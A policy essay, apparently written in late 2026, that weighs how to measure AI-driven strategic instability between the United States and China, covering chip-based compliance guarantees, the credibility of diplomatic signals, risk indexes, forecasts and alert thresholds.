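As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 data centres and may be hiding a banned training run in one of them. If they all look alike from outside, inspectors have to visit 90 to have a 90% chance of finding it. If some visible feature narrows the suspects to ten, nine visits give the same chance. Suppose also that each visit has a 1% chance of revealing a serious secret. The chance of at least one leak is then about 60% with 90 visits, but only about 9% with nine. Better ways of telling data centres apart would therefore catch more cheating and expose fewer secrets.

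AI does badly on both features. The same chips can train a medical model or a targeting system, and large data centres often serve thousands of customers. To find out what a chip is computing, an inspector might have to see a company's code, its customers' data, or the weights of its best model. A visit would also show where the power lines and cooling systems are, which would help a saboteur. A country that fears preventive attack therefore has reason to refuse inspections, and its rival may see the refusal as evidence of a secret project.

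Nuclear inspectors partly solved a milder version of this problem. Under New START, they could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. However, counting covered objects is much easier than finding out what software is doing.

### Guarantees built into chips

James Petrie and colleagues proposed something like those covers for AI in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The idea is to have the chips themselves check that their owner is following a rule, and to tell outsiders only the result. It would work roughly like this:

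1. The governments agree on a rule, for example that no training run may exceed a certain amount of computation unless the model has passed a safety test.
2. Engineers turn the rule into software. Changing it later would require approval from the parties to the agreement.
3. A second processor next to each AI chip monitors what the chip does, and can block work that breaks the rule.
4. A sealed enclosure protects both, and disables them if anyone tries to open it.
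5. The processor issues a cryptographic certificate of compliance. An inspector can check the certificate without seeing the model or the data.

The guarantees are "flexible" because the governments could change the rule without replacing the chips. If the scheme worked, the governments could detect cheating while revealing fewer secrets.

The hardest remaining problem is probably tampering. These enclosures would have to resist a state that owned thousands of chips and could spend years taking them apart in its own laboratories, whereas a bank card only has to resist criminals. One successful method might work on every chip of the same design, so the agreement could go from nearly complete protection to none without the other side noticing.

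Chips already in use don't have the extra processor. China has perhaps a million smuggled Nvidia chips and is developing its own, so inspectors would still have to look for data centres outside the system. Trust would also be a problem, because Chinese officials would reasonably suspect that a chip designed in America contained a hidden off switch, and American officials would suspect the same of a Chinese one. Even if the designers published everything, each side would still have to confirm that the factory had followed the plans. A real off switch would also be a target, because an attacker who seized control of it could disable a country's AI all at once.

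The rule itself is hard to write. Computation is easy to measure, but a better algorithm can produce a more dangerous model with less computation. A chip may be unable to detect whether the model it is running plans deliveries or air strikes. The guarantees therefore suit limits on the size of training runs much better than limits on military use, and they could help verify a waiting period like the one Dario Amodei has suggested. They are still a proposal, and no agreement between the United States and China depends on them.

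### Are the talks just cheap talk?

A sceptic could say that nothing the United States and China have agreed on AI so far is evidence of peaceful intent, because a government that planned to attack would also promise human control and attend meetings. The dialogue also hasn't changed the dispute over Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) predicted that neither side would make a major change in its Taiwan policy.

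Leaders' statements endorsing human control over AI are weak evidence about strategic instability. Leaders would make them about as readily in dangerous times as in calm ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Crisis messages can be more informative, because governments that both want to avoid an accidental war have a reason to tell each other the truth, but a government planning an attack has a reason to send the same messages.

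A message reassures more if an attacker would find it harder to fake. Imagine that a warning satellite fails during a crisis, and its owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival disabled it to prepare an attack. The rival sends a message denying responsibility. Suppose an innocent rival would send such a message 90% of the time and an attacker 60% of the time. The owner's estimate then falls only to 40%. If the message includes technical records that an attacker could convincingly fake just 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 10%. A government that would strike first if its estimate were above 20% would hold back only after the second message.

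Timing can also make a message more credible. A rival that reports its own runaway AI agent before the victim notices gives up surprise, which an attacker would want to keep, and admits an embarrassing failure. One such message through the new channel would therefore be better evidence than several more summits.

Repeated meetings can also gain some value if they continue when one side has an excuse to cancel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington announced tighter chip rules. But both also wanted to preserve their trade truce, which would have been reason enough to meet.

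## How to combine the signals into an assessment

In November 2026, a friendly summit and a tighter chip rule came within days of each other. The main ways to report both are a single index, a table of separate readings, and probability forecasts on questions that resolve by a set date. A table suits strategic instability best because one part of it can ease while another worsens. Forecasts are a useful check on the table because events can prove them wrong.

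### Single indexes

The best-known index of global danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947. The magazine's Science and Security Board decides each year how close to midnight to set the Clock, after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) announced the current setting on 27 January, which is four seconds closer than a year earlier and the closest ever. At the end of the Cold War, the Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight.

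The Clock combines nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI in one number. The board explains its reasons but publishes no formula, so nobody can tell how much of the four-second change was due to AI. The setting also goes out of date. New START expired nine days after the announcement. The United States and China later opened talks on AI, and the board had recommended dialogue about military AI. These events point in opposite directions, and readers will not learn how the board weighs them until its next setting.

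Nobody can test the Doomsday Clock against events, because its seconds to midnight don't correspond to probabilities. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. It draws attention to danger in general well, but it can't show which danger has grown.

Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, built a more transparent index by counting newspaper articles about geopolitical tensions. The main version uses ten newspapers from 1985 onward, and a historical version uses three from 1900 onward. They also publish indexes for 44 countries. A value of 100 is the average for 1985–2019.

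EnergyAI's *Geopolitical Risk Indices* (2026), an unofficial compilation, gives monthly values of 167.67 for January 2026 and 116.70 for February. The February figure combines a reading of 149.57 for threats, well above normal, with one of 84.02 for hostile acts, which is below normal. The overall figure doesn't show this difference. On 1 March the daily index, which is noisier, reached 369. A white paper from Japan's economy ministry, METI, links the 2026 peak to the fighting between Iran and the United States and Israel. Someone who followed only the overall monthly figure would have seen risk falling just before it rose sharply.

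This index is much better validated than the Clock. It spikes around the world wars, the start of the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Higher values also tend to precede lower investment, share prices and employment. *Do geopolitical risks raise or lower inflation?* (Caldara, Conlisk and colleagues, 2026) finds that they precede higher inflation too. These results show that the index tracks something that matters to the economy, but they don't show that it can warn of a first strike.

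SUERF's *Assessing structural geopolitical risk* similarly criticizes existing indexes for mostly measuring events, uncertainty or perceptions rather than the conditions that make a shock more likely. Strategic instability is one such condition, and it would grow without any newspaper coverage if a navy secretly learned to track its rival's submarines. The country indexes also capture the American perspective on each country, as Caldara and Iacoviello explain, so an index for China reveals little about what Chinese leaders fear.

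*The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) uses a language model to rate how much risk each of about five million news articles describes, instead of searching for combinations of words as the older method did. This reduces false positives, such as an article about a war film, but the index still covers only what journalists knew and chose to print.

### How weights can reverse the verdict

An index of strategic instability would have to give a weight to each part of the definition. Suppose that over one year two governments set up a well-run hotline and keep their forces further apart, while both pour money into larger AI models and drop safety checks to keep up. An analyst scores the change in each part from −3 (much better) to +3 (much worse). Striking first gets −3, racing gets +2 and attacking early gets +1. (These scores are invented.)

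| Weight on striking first | Weight on racing | Weight on attacking early | Index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | −0.75 | Better |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | No change |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | +0.50 | Worse |

All three analysts agree on every fact, but the one who weights the signals equally would report no change in a year when every signal moved, because the increases and decreases cancel out.

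No technical method can find the right weights, because they depend on how much extra racing one would accept in return for a calmer crisis. They also depend on the time horizon. Someone worried about the next month should care most about the temptation to strike first, but the race might matter more over the next decade. A weighted sum also leaves out how the parts affect each other, since a race can produce weapons that make the next crisis more dangerous.

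Reporting only the worst of the three scores would stop an improvement in one part from hiding a deterioration in another. But it would ignore the new hotline, which seems wrong if the hotline prevents a war.

### Tables of separate readings

*Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) describes a table of this kind from the Council on Foreign Relations. In November 2025, the Council's staff sent a list of thirty possible conflicts to about 15,000 officials, academics and other experts. About 620 replied, rating each conflict's likelihood in 2026 and its impact on American interests as high, moderate or low. A severe crisis over Taiwan involving the United States received a moderate likelihood, which the survey defines as an even chance, and a high impact.

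Such a table is useful because a reader can disagree with one row and still use the others. It also separates likelihood from harm, unlike the Doomsday Clock.

The survey's forecasts can be partly tested. Experts gave 28 of the 30 conflicts a moderate or high likelihood, so by the survey's own definitions at least about 14 of them should have happened in 2026. However, it would be hard to agree on a count, because several entries depend on judging whether a conflict "intensifies" or a crisis is "severe". The low response rate is another weakness, since respondents may have been more worried than those who did not reply.

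The survey leaves out broad technological trends because Stares considers them too difficult to judge over twelve months. AI therefore appears only as a tool in a possible cyberattack on American infrastructure. A table about strategic instability from advanced AI can't leave out AI trends, so it has to tie them to events observable within a year, such as a new rule or an unanswered call.

A long table can still mislead if several rows share a cause, so it helps to name the likely cause of each reading.

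### Probability forecasts on dated questions

A dated question asks whether a defined event will happen by a certain day. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation* (2025) is a careful example. It asked whether the forces of China and Taiwan would have a lethal confrontation, defined as at least two deaths across both sides, before 1 October 2026. It also had a rule for deciding who counts as a member of the forces when that is unclear.

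The available forecasts about Taiwan differ widely, mostly because they concern different events. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers several deadlines. *Recent PLA Military Activity* (Project Muninn, 2026), an anonymous page, records prices from Polymarket, a betting market whose prices can be read as probabilities. *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term* (Strom, 2026) relays a Reuters report on what American officials think.

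| Event | Deadline | Estimate | Who made it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crisis over Taiwan | End of 2026 | Even chance | About 620 experts, November 2025 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | End of 2026 | 9% | Polymarket traders, April 2026 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2028 | 10% | Metaculus forecasters, November 2025 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2028 | "Unlikely" | US officials, October 2026 |
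| Full blockade of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus forecasters, November 2025 |

Dated forecasts are easy to update. In April, Polymarket gave a 9% chance of an invasion by the end of 2026 and a 7% chance of one by the end of September, which left 2% for the last three months of the year. September passed without an invasion, so if traders had learned nothing else, the forecast for the end of 2026 should have fallen to about 2%. An index has no comparable rule for how to adjust it when nothing happens.

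Forecasts can also measure how informative a signal is. Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* shows a 10% chance of an invasion if China disavows force and 41% if it does not, so the odds of an invasion are about six times as high without the disavowal. Only 19 people contributed to the forecast. The figures also don't show that a disavowal would prevent an invasion, because a Chinese government willing to disavow force would already be less inclined to attack.

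Forecasts of wars are much harder to validate than forecasts of elections. Suppose one forecaster says every year that the chance of a US-China war is 4%, and another says 1%. Twenty years of peace would have a 44% chance if the first is right and an 82% chance if the second is, so they would favour the second forecaster by less than two to one. That is probably too little evidence to settle the disagreement, and it would take too long to collect.

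Invasion forecasts are also a poor measure of instability from AI, which can grow without a war, while a war over Taiwan could have other causes. Questions about the signals themselves would fit better, and forecasters could build up a record on them within a few years:

- Will either government say publicly, before 1 July 2027, who answers the US-China channel for AI incidents?
- Will Washington extend its November 2026 chip rule to more countries before 1 July 2027?
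- Will the Pentagon publish an error rate for AI-assisted intelligence reports before 1 January 2028?

### The United States and China in December 2026

Over the past year, AI has probably increased the pressure on the United States and China to race. It may have slightly strengthened the reasons to strike first in a crisis, but it has not clearly changed the reasons to attack early. These judgements are original to this assessment and have no government or institute's endorsement. The table shows the direction of each change since December 2025. Low confidence means a 55–65% chance that the direction is right, and moderate confidence means 65–80%.

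| Part, direction and confidence | Signal | Points to | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first: slightly worse, low confidence | An AI error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship | Worse | US push to deploy military AI quickly |
| | The Pentagon spreads AI widely after cutting its testing staff | Worse | US push to deploy military AI quickly |
| | The United States plans Golden Dome and radar satellites | Worse | US defence plans |
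| | The two countries agree on an AI incident channel | Better | Summit diplomacy |
| Racing: worse, moderate confidence | The US administration resists AI limits and cites competitors | Worse | US wish to keep its AI lead |
| | The November chip rule costs American firms sales | Worse | US wish to keep its AI lead |
| | China proposes export controls on AI technology | Slightly worse | The blocked sale of Manus |
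| | AI company leaders call for a slowdown | Better | Rapid AI progress |
| Attacking early: no clear change, low confidence | The November chip rule makes US supplies less dependable | Worse | US wish to keep its AI lead |
| | AI does a growing share of AI research | Worse | Rapid AI progress |
| | Chinese experts foresee no profound disadvantage | Better | None obvious |
| | Trump and Xi keep meeting and preserve their trade truce | Better | Summit diplomacy |

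Eight rows suggest that stability is getting worse and four that it is getting better, but the eight have only about five causes. Two of those causes, the push to deploy military AI and the wish to keep the AI lead, may be a single policy of staying ahead of China. The count should therefore not influence the assessment much.

#### Striking first

The argument that each government has a slightly stronger reason to strike first depends mainly on p, its estimate of the chance that the other will attack. The main evidence is the ship incident and the Pentagon's rollout of AI tools, but both probably result from the same haste, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than either would be alone.

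There is no good evidence that AI raised F, the value of starting a war, in 2026. Neither country seems able to find most of the other's missile trucks or submarines. Golden Dome and the radar satellites could change this, but for now they are mostly plans, and it is unclear how far AI is responsible for them.

The new incident channel might lower p in a crisis if someone answers it. Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026), this first three-way meeting produced only general language on nuclear risks, so it adds little to the assessment.

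The judgement would change from "slightly worse" to "no worse" if the channel carried even one prompt warning about a real AI incident before the press reported it.

#### Racing

The evidence for racing is stronger because the November chip rule is costly to American companies. The administration has also cited competitors when resisting limits on AI. Both actions have other possible explanations, such as fear of Chinese hacking and a general dislike of regulation, so confidence is only moderate.

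Most of this evidence concerns Washington, but that does not weaken the judgement, because the working definition requires only one government to have a stronger reason to race. Beijing's draft controls look more like an attempt to keep companies such as Manus from leaving than evidence of racing. If China is not racing, an American offer of restraint would be more likely to succeed.

The company leaders' appeal for a slowdown is a sign of restraint, but they don't control national policy, and they made it because AI was improving so quickly. The judgement would change if the United States offered China a mutual, verified waiting period between AI generations.

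#### Attacking early

A preventive attack over AI still looks unlikely. The best Chinese models are only months behind, and Chinese experts reportedly don't expect to fall behind for good. The summits may also have made an attack less likely. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts think Trump gained little from the three meetings while Xi strengthened his global position. If Xi agrees, continued peace is worth more to him (a higher P).

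The political context is also fairly calm. American officials now think an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is unlikely, partly because an anti-corruption purge has delayed the Chinese army's preparations and partly because Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who also thinks the purge rules out an invasion for at least two years. Neither reason involves AI, so this is evidence about the danger in general and not about AI's part in it. The calm also may not last, since both reasons are temporary.

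Confidence is low because the two worrying signals concern expectations, which can change quickly. If AI research suddenly speeds up in American laboratories and Chinese companies cannot get enough chips to keep up, a gap of months could start to look permanent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also lists the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the current détente. If a senior Chinese leader said that China could not tolerate a lasting American lead in AI, the judgement would change to "worse".

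### Setting thresholds in advance

A threshold is a reading at which someone has agreed in advance to respond. Where it should lie depends on the costs of the response. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, B the loss that the response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of responding if it is not. Responding is worthwhile when qB is greater than (1 − q)C, or when

q > C / (B + C).

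With invented costs and B = 50 throughout, the thresholds are very different:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Respond if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | 1 | 2% |
| Call to the rival | 5 | 9% |
| Request for an inspection | 20 | 29% |
| Higher military alert | 100 | 67% |

A false military alert does the most harm because the rival may respond with its own alert. In the earlier example, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised the chance of growing instability from 5% to about 14%. On these figures, a 14% chance would justify a review and a call, but not an inspection request or an alert.

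In practice, each response needs a trigger that duty officers can recognise without doing algebra. For the United States and China, these seem reasonable:

- A review should follow when two signals with different causes worsen for the same part of the definition within three months. People who did not write the last assessment should carry it out, and they should also look for evidence of improvement.
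- A call should follow when an unexplained AI fault or intrusion affects either country's military networks or warning systems. It should go out within an hour, with a question about what happened and no accusation.
- An inspection request should follow when satellite images or power use suggest a training run larger than the two countries have agreed to allow. They have no such agreement yet, so for now one government could only invite the other to explain.

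The rule should include the response. CNAS advises the American government to track the inputs to AGI and the points at which frontier models reach important levels of performance, and it also recommends the exercise on how to stop China from developing AGI. The same reading could therefore lead to a phone call or to sabotage, and officials who had not chosen between them beforehand would have to choose when they were most frightened.

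Thresholds also need a rule for lowering the level of concern. Without one, every scare, even a false alarm, leaves it a little higher. For example, a review could lapse after 60 days unless a second, unrelated signal supports it.

### False alarms and missed ones

If the chance of real danger is 14%, about six in seven calls would be false alarms. That is acceptable as long as an unnecessary call does little harm and the rival keeps answering. If so many false alarms made Chinese officials slower to respond, a call would prevent less harm. If B fell from 50 to 20 as a result, the threshold for calling would rise from 9% to 20%, and a 14% chance of danger would no longer justify a call.

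What an agency reports also depends on which mistakes it is blamed for. If it expects blame for every missed attack and none for false alarms, it will report almost everything, as the KGB's officers did under RYAN. It will wait too long to give a warning if politicians mock it for false alarms. One remedy is to record both missed attacks and false alarms, and to judge analysts on the whole record.

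Missing a sign of pressure to strike first, the first part of the definition, is probably worse than missing a sign of a race, the second part. A government that notices a race six months late has lost time but can still negotiate, whereas it may not get another chance to negotiate if it fails to notice that its rival expects to be attacked. So it makes sense to accept more false alarms about a first strike, provided the response is mild, such as a call.

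### No past cases to learn from

Analysts of AI and war have nothing like the record of thousands of accidents that insurers use to set the weights in their models. Even a small table would need a lot of data, because twelve signals, each present or absent, can combine in 4,096 ways.

Analysts can test their method by having two teams fill in the table separately. If the teams disagree about most of the directions, the confidence levels are too high. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have read the same newspapers and made the same mistakes. Checking whether the method would have warned of the danger in the war scare of 1983 is less useful, because analysts already know what happened and would find it hard not to choose rows that give the right answer.

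### Signals that governments learn to manage

Once governments know which signals outsiders watch, they can produce the reassuring ones and hide the rest. For example, if analysts count rules on human control, a government can keep the rules but stop enforcing them, and if analysts count meetings, it can hold more of them.

A government can make a good signal useless by hiding it, and analysts may not notice. For example, a signal that appears in 60% of dangerous periods and 20% of others has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a government learns to hide it in half of the dangerous periods, it appears in only 30% of them and the ratio falls to 1.5. If the government hides it in two-thirds of them, the ratio falls to 1 and the signal no longer helps distinguish dangerous periods from others. An analyst who still used the old ratio would also be too reassured by the signal's absence.

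Acts that take a lot of money or effort are harder to fake, so they should stay useful as signals for longer. Keeping a few signals private also helps, as does comparing what a government publishes with what it cannot easily control, such as electricity use or the movements of engineers.

Prediction markets have a similar weakness. A government that knew its rival was watching the prices could place bets to mislead it, at a trivial cost compared with moving an army. But the prices may also contain real warnings. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that large bets on unlikely military events on Polymarket won 52% of the time, far more often than such bets should, which suggests that some bettors had access to secrets.

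### Published alarms that make things worse

A published assessment can change what it measures. If an American agency announced that China had a growing reason to attack early, Chinese officials might conclude that Washington was preparing the public for an American strike. Their estimate of p would rise, and the agency would then find more signs of Chinese alarm.

The warnings about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 are a mild example of how an alarm can affect the risk it warns about. Xi had reportedly ordered his forces to be *able* to take Taiwan by then, which Strom distinguishes from a plan to invade that year. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that the countdown has distorted priorities and caused needless panic. But the date could also have encouraged Taiwan to prepare, making an invasion less likely, so alarms aren't always harmful. Horvitz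 (2026), in *Can prediction markets create the future they predict?*, raises the same problem about betting on wars.

Secrecy is a poor solution, because outsiders can't correct an assessment they never see, and a leak would look worse than publication. A government can reduce the harm of publishing by assessing its own conduct in the same table as its rival's and giving improvements as much prominence as dangers. If a finding is very alarming, the government could first ask the rival for an explanation, then publish the answer alongside the finding.
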